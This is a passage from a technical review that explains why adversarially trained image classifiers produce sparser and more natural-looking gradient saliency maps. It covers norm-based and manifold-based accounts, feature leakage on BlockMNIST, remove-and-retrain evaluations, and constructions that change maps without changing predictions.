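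### Why an ℓ∞ budget favours sparse gradients

The gradients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, but their $\ell_1$ norms are 1 and 2. With a budget of 0.1, an $\ell_2$ attacker raises the loss by 0.1 in either case, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker raises it by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore favors the concentrated gradient, while training against $\ell_2$ attacks favors neither.

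This comparison holds the $\ell_2$ norm fixed, but training instead requires the output to differ between classes. Suppose two images from different classes differ by $(2, 1)$, and a linear classifier $w \cdot x$ has to give them outputs that differ by 1. The weights with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm are $(0.5, 0)$, which use only the pixel that differs most, so the $\ell_1$ penalty gives a sparse map. The weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm are $(0.4, 0.2)$, a scaled copy of the difference between the images, so the $\ell_2$ penalty gives a map that looks like the data.

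For one-layer classifiers, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* contains a proof that doesn't require the attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, to be small. The proof applies to a group of features that are independent of the rest given the label. Let $a$ be their average association with the label, weighted by how much the classifier uses each feature. The average change in the size of their weights from a training step is at most a positive multiple of $a - \epsilon$, so the weights shrink on average when $a$ is below the budget. The example from Tsipras and colleagues fits this rule because its weak inputs had a strength of 0.04 and the attacker's budget was 0.08.

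Experiments in the same paper suggest that the effect extends to deep networks and that sparse weights don't explain it there. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training raised the Gini index of integrated gradients maps by 0.081. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights raised it by 0.022 and reduced accuracy slightly more. On MNIST, the increases were 0.06 with adversarial training and 0.004 with the penalty.

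Gong and colleagues extended the argument to other penalties. If the attacker pays a cost $h(\delta)$ instead of facing a fixed limit, training penalizes the gradient by

$$h^*(g) = \max_\delta \big( g \cdot \delta - h(\delta) \big)$$

Someone who wants maps with a particular structure can therefore work backward to an attack that produces it.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of the norm argument for nonlinear networks. They studied two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their training objective has three parts:

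$$\text{average loss} \; + \; \epsilon V_\epsilon(f) \; + \; \lambda R(\theta)$$

For each training image, the attacker tries to push the network's output $f$ towards the wrong class. $V_\epsilon$ is the average distance it can push the output, divided by $\epsilon$. $R$ is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that keeps them from growing without limit.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of images $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. One allowed schedule has $n$ hidden units and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. Under such a schedule, some sequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers that achieve this loss, the limit has the smallest value of

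$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Here $\mu$ is the distribution of images and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda / \epsilon$. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures the complexity of $f$ by the smallest weight decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent it.

In the limit, adversarial training breaks ties between equally good classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane. In a central square, both labels were equally likely, so the data didn't determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Standard training gave a boundary that oscillated strongly, while adversarial training gave simpler ones. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the boundary ran roughly diagonally. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it had stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero component.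 The gradients became sparse even though the example contains no objects.

The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to image classifiers. It does not cover deep networks, and its objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for particular losses, although the two gave similar results in experiments. The weight decay must shrink at the same rate as the budget. The theorem also assumes that the images have a positive probability density everywhere in the region considered, which describes photographs poorly. In the theorem, breaking ties does not reduce accuracy, whereas adversarially trained networks with practical budgets often lose a good deal of it.

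### Testing the prediction with Hoyer sparsity

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and five random seeds for each, and also examined ResNet50 networks that another group had trained on ImageNet. In both cases, larger budgets reduced the gradient's average $\ell_1$ norm and left more of its components below fixed thresholds. Even small budgets that hardly affected accuracy had this effect, as one would expect from tie-breaking. But counting small components can mislead, because dividing every derivative by ten puts more components below the threshold without changing the map's pattern.

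Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient with $d$ components, it is

$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

It ranges from 0, when all components have the same size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change the score. For the gradients above, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ scores $(2 - 1)/1 = 1$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ scores $(2 - 2)/1 = 0$.

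Hoyer sparsity also rose with the $\ell_\infty$ budget on both data sets. Changing the weight decay of a normally trained ResNet18 barely affected Hoyer sparsity. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks lowered the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm but did not make the gradient more concentrated, and Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the budget grew. These two controls are the best evidence that the $\ell_\infty$ norm causes the sparsity, because a general effect of robustness or regularization should have raised sparsity in them too.

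The size of the effect varies. For two-layer networks that told frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. This is equivalent to a map spread evenly over 65% of the 3,072 colour values instead of 78%. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network had many more derivatives close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. Bhusal and colleagues found almost no increase in the Gini index on ImageNette, where their adversarially trained network was hardly robust, correctly classifying 12.2% of attacked images, compared with 54.3% on CIFAR-10.

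An earlier result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conflicts with this. They plotted the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient against the average $\ell_2$ norm and found a nearly straight line with the same slope for every training method, including training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the ratio of these norms, so a constant ratio would mean that no method made the gradients sparser. Their networks were smaller, and they measured the loss gradient, which may explain the difference. An $\ell_1$ penalty also doesn't guarantee sparsity, because a network can lower the penalty by shrinking every derivative by the same factor.

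Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for the wrong classes. On a photograph of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained networks' gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were sparser and more structured than the standard network's. This is only one photograph, but better features for recognizing tennis balls are unlikely to explain a tidier "tennis ball" map of a hummingbird.

### Does a sparse gradient mean that fewer pixels matter?

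In the linear examples, a sparse gradient means that the classifier uses fewer inputs. Duan, Chen and colleagues reported something similar for deep networks in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*. They found that a few features dominate the predictions after $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, which they saw as a weakness.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, tried to remove the weakness by adding a loss term during adversarial training that pulled the direction of the network's gradient towards the direction of a standard network's gradient. The results below are for ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. The last column gives the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm as a percentage of the standard network's.

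| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 0% | 0.544 | 100% |
| Adversarial | 70.7% | 33.3% | 0.933 | 1.9% |
| Adversarial, with gradient term | 72.2% | 31.2% | 0.694 | 2.0% |

The last two networks have nearly the same $\ell_1$ norm and nearly the same robustness, but one has a much sparser map, so most of that sparsity wasn't needed to resist attacks. The $\ell_1$ penalty makes a sparse gradient easy to reach, but less sparse gradients can have about the same penalty.

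The networks also behaved differently when Chen and colleagues added strong noise to the pixels with the highest scores. The adversarially trained network made errors on about 70% of images, but only about 10% with the gradient term. This supports the idea that training changed what the network relies on, but two other results complicate that interpretation. The adversarially trained network was also more fragile than the standard one when the noise hit randomly chosen pixels, so its fragility wasn't confined to the pixels the map highlighted. And on CIFAR-100, adversarial training made the maps sparser, raising the Gini index from 0.530 to 0.666, but it also made the network more resistant to noise on the top pixels. A sparser map may mean that the network depends on fewer pixels, but researchers have to measure this for each network.

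### Why robust gradients can resemble the image

Sparsity doesn't explain why the gradients in the pictures by Tsipras and colleagues followed visible edges. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a reason. They defined the alignment between an image and its map as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

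where $S$ is the logit of the predicted class. The alignment equals the length of $x$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the map, so it is largest when the map is a copy of the image or of its negative.

For a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$, the shortest change that flips the label has length $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_2$, which is exactly the alignment. For the image $(3, 4)$, the weights $(1, 0)$ put the decision boundary at a distance of 3. The weights $(3, 4)$ put it at a distance of 5, the largest possible, and the map is a copy of the image. But a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so that gradient can't closely match many different images.

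In a ReLU network, the gradient varies from image to image, and the logit splits exactly into two parts:

$$S(x) = x \cdot \nabla S(x) + \beta(x)$$

The second part comes from the biases, the constants that each layer adds. Without biases, alignment still equals the distance to the boundary if we estimate that distance by a linear approximation and use the gradient of the difference between the top logit and its closest rival. With biases, the distance can exceed the alignment by up to $|\beta| / \|\nabla S\|_2$, where $\beta$ and $\nabla S$ both refer to that difference. An ordinary saliency map weakens the link further because it shows the gradient of one logit, while the boundary depends on two. The network may also stop being linear before the boundary, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

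Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks made robust with a gradient penalty. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the boundary also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off. But within any one ImageNet network, photographs farther from the boundary did not have visibly better-aligned maps. The researchers think the average trend arises partly because the penalty makes the networks more linear. As they strengthened the penalty, alignment grew from less than 55% of their upper bound on the distance to almost 85%.

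Alignment is also a weak measure of semantic focus. It ignores the sign of $x \cdot \nabla S(x)$, and in the ImageNet networks this product had a median near zero, so the map pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. A map also scores higher for resembling any part of the picture, whether that part is the dog or the lawn. Guided backpropagation would score very well, because it nearly reproduces the photograph even when a convolutional network has random weights.

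### Gradients close to the image manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers often assume that photographs lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. From any photograph, a few directions, such as those that change the lighting or the pose, lead to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead to images that no camera would take.

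Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) proposed in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training moves gradients closer to this manifold. To estimate an image's distance from the manifold, they trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct images, then measured the distance between the image and its reconstruction. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, images altered to fool an adversarially trained network were closer to the manifold than those altered to fool a standard one. They were closer still when the network had been trained against stronger attacks.

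Kim and colleagues conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so the shortest path across it leads off the data manifold. Adversarial training would remove the tilt, because a tilted boundary lies so close to the data that it is easy to cross. They tested this explanation only on two-dimensional data. Their evidence from images is indirect, because it came from large 40-step attacks, which can end up far from where the first gradient pointed. A generative network may also reconstruct smooth alterations more easily than speckled ones, in which case part of the result reflects smoothness.

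They then used the gradients to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained new classifiers on what was left. The stronger the original network's adversarial training, the more this reduced the new classifiers' accuracy. The gradients had therefore become better at identifying pixels that carry information about the label. This doesn't show that the gradients had become better at identifying what the original network used, because the test measured the accuracy of the new classifiers.

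### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the connection exact for very small changes. They split the gradient of an output $f$ into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Small random noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by about $g \cdot u$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2 \|g\|^2$. Keeping only the part of the noise that points off the manifold, $u_{\text{off}}$, gives $\sigma^2 \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. As $\sigma$ goes to zero,

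$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Changes off the manifold therefore leave a network's output unchanged exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. For example, suppose the two pixels of every real image are equally bright. The classifier $3x_1 + x_2$ has the gradient $(3, 1)$, which splits into $(2, 2)$ along the manifold and $(1, -1)$ off it. The off-manifold part makes up $2/10$ of the gradient's squared length. The gradient of $2x_1 + 2x_2$ has no off-manifold part, yet this classifier gives the same output as the first on every real image.

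This example also suggests why robust training removes the off-manifold part first. A gradient penalty applies equally to all directions:

$$L + \lambda \|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda \|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

But shrinking $g_{\text{on}}$ eventually raises the loss, because the network needs it to tell real images apart, while shrinking $g_{\text{off}}$ does not. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof for deep networks.

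Their experiments are consistent with it. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or $\ell_2$ attacks, and estimated 128 on-manifold directions at each image. As the robust training got stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

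To measure how natural the gradients looked, the researchers compared them with those of a diffusion model, a generative network that estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. As robustness increased, the similarity rose and then fell, and they distinguish three regimes. *Weakly robust* networks are accurate but have noisy gradients. *Bayes-aligned* networks, named after the best possible classifier for the data (the Bayes optimal classifier), are accurate, insensitive to off-manifold changes, and have the most natural-looking gradients. *Excessively robust* networks ignore even realistic changes to the image, and both their accuracy and their gradients get worse, so more adversarial training doesn't always give better-looking maps.

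*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that the manifold account leaves a lot unexplained. It examines a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class, and compares the main directions of this set with those in which natural images vary most. The match was about chance level for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This is compatible with the results of Srinivas and colleagues, who measured directions around individual photographs, because a network with natural-looking gradients at photographs may still classify very unnatural images elsewhere in input space as members of a class.

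### When the manifold leads to the object

Being on the manifold isn't enough to put the bright pixels on the object, since a realistic change to the lawn is on the manifold too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. For the best possible classifier,

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x) \, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

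At distractor pixels, the gradient of $\log p(x \mid j)$ is the same for every class $j$, so the two terms cancel and the map is dark. If dogs and cats appear equally often on every background, the ideal map marks only the animal.

The researchers tested this with images containing a handwritten digit and the letter "A" above or below it, a variation on the earlier BlockMNIST data set. The letter was always the same, so it gave no information about the label. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and $\ell_2$ adversarial training made this difference much larger. The experiment altered each part of the image and measured the network's response, so it provides evidence of what the network relies on without using a saliency map.

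The result depends on the letter carrying no information about the label. If most dogs in a data set stand on lawns, the lawn is part of the signal, and the ideal classifier's map should mark it. Srinivas and colleagues expect backgrounds to be part of the signal in data sets with many varied classes, where nearly every background is more common with some labels than with others. ImageNet is probably such a data set.

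### Two kinds of tidiness

The norm and manifold accounts explain different kinds of tidiness. Kim and colleagues described the gradients of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks as "very sparse but discontinuous" and those of $\ell_2$-trained networks as smooth but less sparse. The norm account predicts the sparse $\ell_\infty$ maps, but the manifold account is needed to explain the smooth $\ell_2$ maps, because $\ell_2$ training made gradients look more natural without raising their Hoyer sparsity.

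Both effects can occur in one network. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) describes adversarial training as two forces, one from each term of the first-order approximation. On this view, the data determine what the map resembles, because the ordinary loss turns the decision boundary so that gradients point towards regions where real images are common, and the penalty determines how concentrated the map is by smoothing the network. For a given $\epsilon$, this smoothing is strongest for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because a gradient's $\ell_1$ norm is never smaller than its $\ell_2$ norm.

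If a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks has a sparser map than a standard network, the sparsity is not evidence that its features are more semantically focused. The norm account predicts sparser maps for any data, including points in a plane. The network may well rely on fewer pixels, but the $\ell_1$ norm does not favour pixels on the object over pixels in the background.

A map that looks more like the photograph is somewhat more informative, because it suggests that the network has become less sensitive to changes that never occur in photographs. The network can change in this way and still classify every real photograph as before. For example, if two pixels are equal in every real image, the classifiers $3x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ give the same output on all of them, but the first map ranks $x_1 $ above $x_2$ and the second ranks them equally. The second map is no better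 a guide to how the first classifier reacts to a change in a single pixel. If the background of the photographs correlates with the label, a gradient can also lie entirely along the manifold of real images and still be brightest on the background.

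## Can two networks use the same pixels and give different maps?

The classifiers $3x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1 + 2x_2$ give the same output on every image whose two pixels are equal, but their gradient maps differ. To test whether trained networks can do the same, researchers need images in which they already know which pixels carry the label. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made such images by stacking one small image on another.

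### A digit and an uninformative patch

Each image in Shah and colleagues' data set, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the image's label. The other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which is the same for both labels. They chose this design because objects appear in different parts of different photographs, and because backgrounds contain edges and other simple patterns that objects also have.

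They trained a ResNet18 and a fully connected network on these images, both normally and adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget. All the networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images, which was possible only by using the digit. The predictions also stayed the same for almost every image when the researchers set every pixel in the patch's block to zero.

The gradient maps nevertheless look quite different. The bright pixels are on both the digit and the patch for the standard networks, but only on the digit for the adversarially trained networks. The same difference appeared with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits.

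Blanking the patch hardly ever changed a prediction of either kind of network. Someone who saw only these maps would probably conclude, wrongly, that the standard networks used the patch and that adversarial training stopped them from using it. The maps became tidier because they showed the same reliance more accurately, which is one of the three possible causes of a tidier map.

The blanking test is coarse, however, because it records only the predicted label. Shah and colleagues also made occlusion maps, which show how much the network's output changes when a small square covers each part of the image. For standard networks, these maps marked the patch as well as the digit, so covering part of the patch changed the output somewhat, though rarely enough to change the label.

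### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues propose an explanation based on the random order of the blocks. Because the digit can be in either block, a network must be able to detect digits in both. If the digit in one image is in the bottom block, a faint digit-like stroke in the top block could still change the logit a little. The gradient measures such small changes, so the map highlights the top block too. The researchers call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images.

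The researchers tested the idea by fixing the digit at the top of every image. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version marked the digit but not the patch. When the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these networks had not learned to read digits there. The patch was the same in both versions of the data set, so the patch itself can't explain why the standard networks' maps had marked it in the earlier version.

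A small example shows how the two kinds of map can arise. Suppose an image has five inputs. One of them, in a random position, equals the label $+1$ or $-1$, and the other four are zero. A network can find the label by adding up the inputs. Another network can apply a threshold to each input before adding:

$$f_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i, \qquad f_{\text{thr}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[ \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1) \big]$$

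The threshold network ignores any input between $-1/3$ and $1/3$. The table compares the networks on the image $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$.

| | Sum network | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Output after an attacker lowers every input by 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Output after the second input changes from 0 to −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks classify every unaltered image correctly, but the sum network's map marks all five inputs, while the threshold network's marks only one. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 would select the threshold network over the sum network, because the attack changes the sign of the sum network's output.

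Shah and colleagues proved that leakage of this kind can occur in standard networks. Each of their images consists of many blocks, and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units that separate the two classes by the largest possible margin. Standard training leads to such a network if it converges. If the noise is small enough, there is at least one such network whose gradient reveals only where the signal can occur, not which block contains it. For every image, its gradient is the same size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half.

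The proof doesn't extend to adversarial training. The researchers only conjectured what an adversarially trained network converges to, and the threshold network above has the form they proposed. They showed that the gradient of such a network marks only the input with the signal. Their experiments, which used ten inputs, five of which could contain the signal, were consistent with this. Networks with 10,000 hidden units learned the task perfectly with either kind of training, but the standard networks' gradients gave equal weight to all five possible signal inputs, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients singled out the one that contained the signal.

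The last row of the table shows that a contrary signal in the second input cancels the first input in both networks, so a large change there affects both equally. The threshold network's map doesn't show this, because its gradient at that input is zero. The map is a better guide to what decides this image's label, but it would be a bad guide to what happens if another digit were put in the second place. The networks do respond differently to small changes, as the noise test by Srinivas and colleagues with a digit and the letter "A" showed.

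Changing the attribution method didn't prevent leakage. For standard networks, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and LRP all marked the patch. For adversarially trained networks, only LRP marked it, and only on the ResNet18.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Ordinary photographs have no block known to be irrelevant, so researchers often test maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, even though a picture with holes is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that had scored 76.68% on intact photographs scored 0.5% on these. New networks trained on the damaged photographs scored 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

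Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks:

1. Use the trained network to compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means that the map had found more of the informative pixels.

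An artificial example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, shows why the third step matters. The researchers removed the useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the informative inputs had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and to data sets of birds and food. Removing the pixels that the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and usually less. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants that take the mean square or the variance of the noisy gradients, rather than their mean, did far better than random. The plain gradient seems to have done poorly partly because pixels were ranked by signed score, which puts strongly negative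 pixels last. When the scores were squared, so that only their magnitude affected the ranking, the plain gradient did slightly better than random.

ROAR measures what new networks can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose a network uses only the dog's pixels to recognise dogs, and its map marks exactly those pixels. If most dogs in the data set are on lawns, new networks can learn to use the lawn once the dog is removed. Accuracy then falls very little, so the map gets a bad score even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the new networks differ from the original and that redundant inputs can hide an effect.

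### Comparing the brightest pixels with the darkest

ROAR alone doesn't show whether high-ranked pixels matter more than low-ranked ones, so Shah and colleagues compared the two directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, keeps only a fraction $k$ of the pixels and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k)$ is the accuracy of new networks trained and tested on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels, and $\mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$ is the same for the lowest-ranked. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for telling the classes apart than those with the largest.

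With standard training, the score was positive for fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers and about zero for those on Fashion-MNIST. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes), it was negative whenever the researchers kept less than about 40% of the pixels. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four data sets, and larger perturbation budgets gave higher scores. Three other convolutional networks showed a similar gap on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels kept, they scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training and about 15 points each after adversarial training.

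These results suggest that the BlockMNIST finding extends to real photographs, where adversarial training also made the gradient much better at finding pixels that carry the label. Bhusal and colleagues place adversarial training in a growing body of work holding that an explanation's quality depends on the trained network as well as the attribution method. Researchers who want readable and reasonably faithful gradient maps have a good reason to use adversarial training, if they can accept the loss of accuracy.

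The evidence from photographs is weaker than that from BlockMNIST, though, because DiffROAR can't distinguish a more faithful map from a change in what the network relies on. If adversarial training had made a network switch from weak cues to strong ones, even a perfectly faithful map would score higher. Shah and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. They offer evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar things, but a standard network retrained on the pixels ranked highest for an adversarially trained network was not trained the same way as that network.

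The test may also favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them in ROAR and in ROAD, the related measure that Bhusal and colleagues used. Some of the gain in ROAD from their smoothing block could therefore come from the maps being smoother. If DiffROAR has the same bias, its scores will be too high for adversarially trained networks whose gradients are smooth. New networks could also learn to predict the label from the pattern of deleted pixels, since a dog-shaped mask is evidence of a dog whatever colours remain.

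### A better map from another network

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a way to change the map while keeping the network fixed. They trained several ResNet18 networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one with standard training, another with a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient, and a third with score matching, which trains the gradient to point towards images more typical of the data. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient, replaced the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy remained.

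When the researchers removed pixels from each network's input using that network's own map, the penalized and score-matched networks did better than the standard one. But those networks may simply have tolerated missing pixels better, so the researchers then tested only the standard network, using every network's map to choose the pixels. The maps from the penalized and score-matched networks were better than the standard network's own map at finding pixels that the standard network could do without.

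This result is hard to explain if the maps are tidier only because the network relies on different pixels. In that case, they should have been a worse guide to the standard network than its own maps. The two networks seem to have used many of the same pixels, and the standard network's own gradient was a poor guide to them. The smoothness of the tidier maps may also have contributed. A smooth map removes whole areas of background, while a noisy one leaves holes all over the object, and the holes may do more harm than the loss of information. The experiment also used gradient penalties, which are close to adversarial training only when the perturbation budget is small.

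### Adding the same function to every logit

In all of these experiments, the networks differ to some extent in what they compute. Srinivas and Fleuret also gave a construction in which two networks make exactly the same predictions, with the same confidence, for every possible image. Take a network with logits $S_c(x)$ and add one function $g(x)$ to all of them. The softmax function turns the new logits into the same probabilities as before, because the common factor cancels:

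$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{S_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

However, the map for every class becomes $\nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the map can be almost anything.

For example, suppose a network has the logits $2x_1$ for "dog" and $0$ for "cat". Its "dog" map is $(2, 0)$. Adding $g(x) = 5x_2$ to both logits changes this map to $(2, 5)$, so the second pixel now ranks first. But the probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the logits, which is still $2x_1$, so changing the second pixel cannot affect the prediction.

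Deleting pixels doesn't reveal the problem if researchers record the change in the logit. Changing the second pixel from 1 to 0 lowers the "dog" logit by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from the logits were badly distorted and tended to look the same for every class, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change.

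The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't rule out a large shared function, though this doesn't prove that ordinary networks contain one. Adversarial training doesn't act on the shared function directly, because the weights that combine the logits' gradients into the loss gradient add up to zero and $\nabla g$ cancels. How much of $\nabla g$ remains in a logit map depends on factors such as the network's design, its starting weights and weight decay, and these can differ between two training methods.

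A researcher can remove the shared function by mapping the logarithm of the probability instead. For the correct label, this map is the loss gradient with its sign reversed. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients, so a shared function can't explain the difference they saw. Shah and colleagues repeated their DiffROAR tests with loss gradients and found the same pattern as with logits.

Loss gradients shrink towards zero when the network assigns the right label a probability close to 1, so small irregularities can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that a tiny but rapid ripple in the loss can change its derivative a great deal, so two networks with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients.

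### Shifting the input

Two networks can also give different maps because they receive the same picture in different codes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared a network that reads MNIST digits with black as 0 and white as 1 to one that reads them with black as −1 and white as 0. The second network's images are the first's with a constant $m$ added, so $x' = x + m$. Both networks have the same weights. Only the biases of the first layer differ:

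$$b' = b - w \cdot m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot x' + b' = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Every unit in the first layer therefore has the same value in both networks, and so does every unit in the layers above. The networks give the same answer for every picture, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

The gradient is the same too, because it depends on the weights and on which units are active. Guided backpropagation also gave identical maps. Gradient times input did not:

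$$x' \odot \nabla S = x \odot \nabla S + m \odot \nabla S$$

In the first code, the black background is zero, so only the ink can have a nonzero score. In the second, the white ink is zero, so only pixels that aren't fully white can have one. For example, suppose the classifier is $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the image is $(1, 0)$, with one white pixel and one black. The output is 3 and the map is $(3, 0)$. In the second code, the same image is $(0, -1)$ and the classifier is $3x'_1 + 2x'_2 + 5$. The output is still 3, but the map is $(0, -2)$.

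Integrated gradients can give the two networks the same map or different ones, depending on the baseline. A black baseline shifts with the pixel encoding, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. A baseline of zero represents black in one network's encoding and white in the other's, so the maps differ. Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. The maps then changed even with a uniform baseline set to the darkest value, because that baseline doesn't move with such a shift. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

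This matters for comparing training methods because published networks often preprocess pixels differently. If one network centres each colour on zero and the other doesn't, a difference between their gradient-times-input maps may reflect only the preprocessing. Shifting the pixel values doesn't change plain gradients, but rescaling them does. If one network's red values are twice as large as the other's for the same picture, its derivatives for red are half as large.

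Neither construction violates implementation invariance, because the shared function changes the logits and the shift changes the inputs. The guarantee applies to the mathematical function given to the attribution method, which isn't quite the same as the classifier's behaviour on photographs.

### Nearly identical photographs

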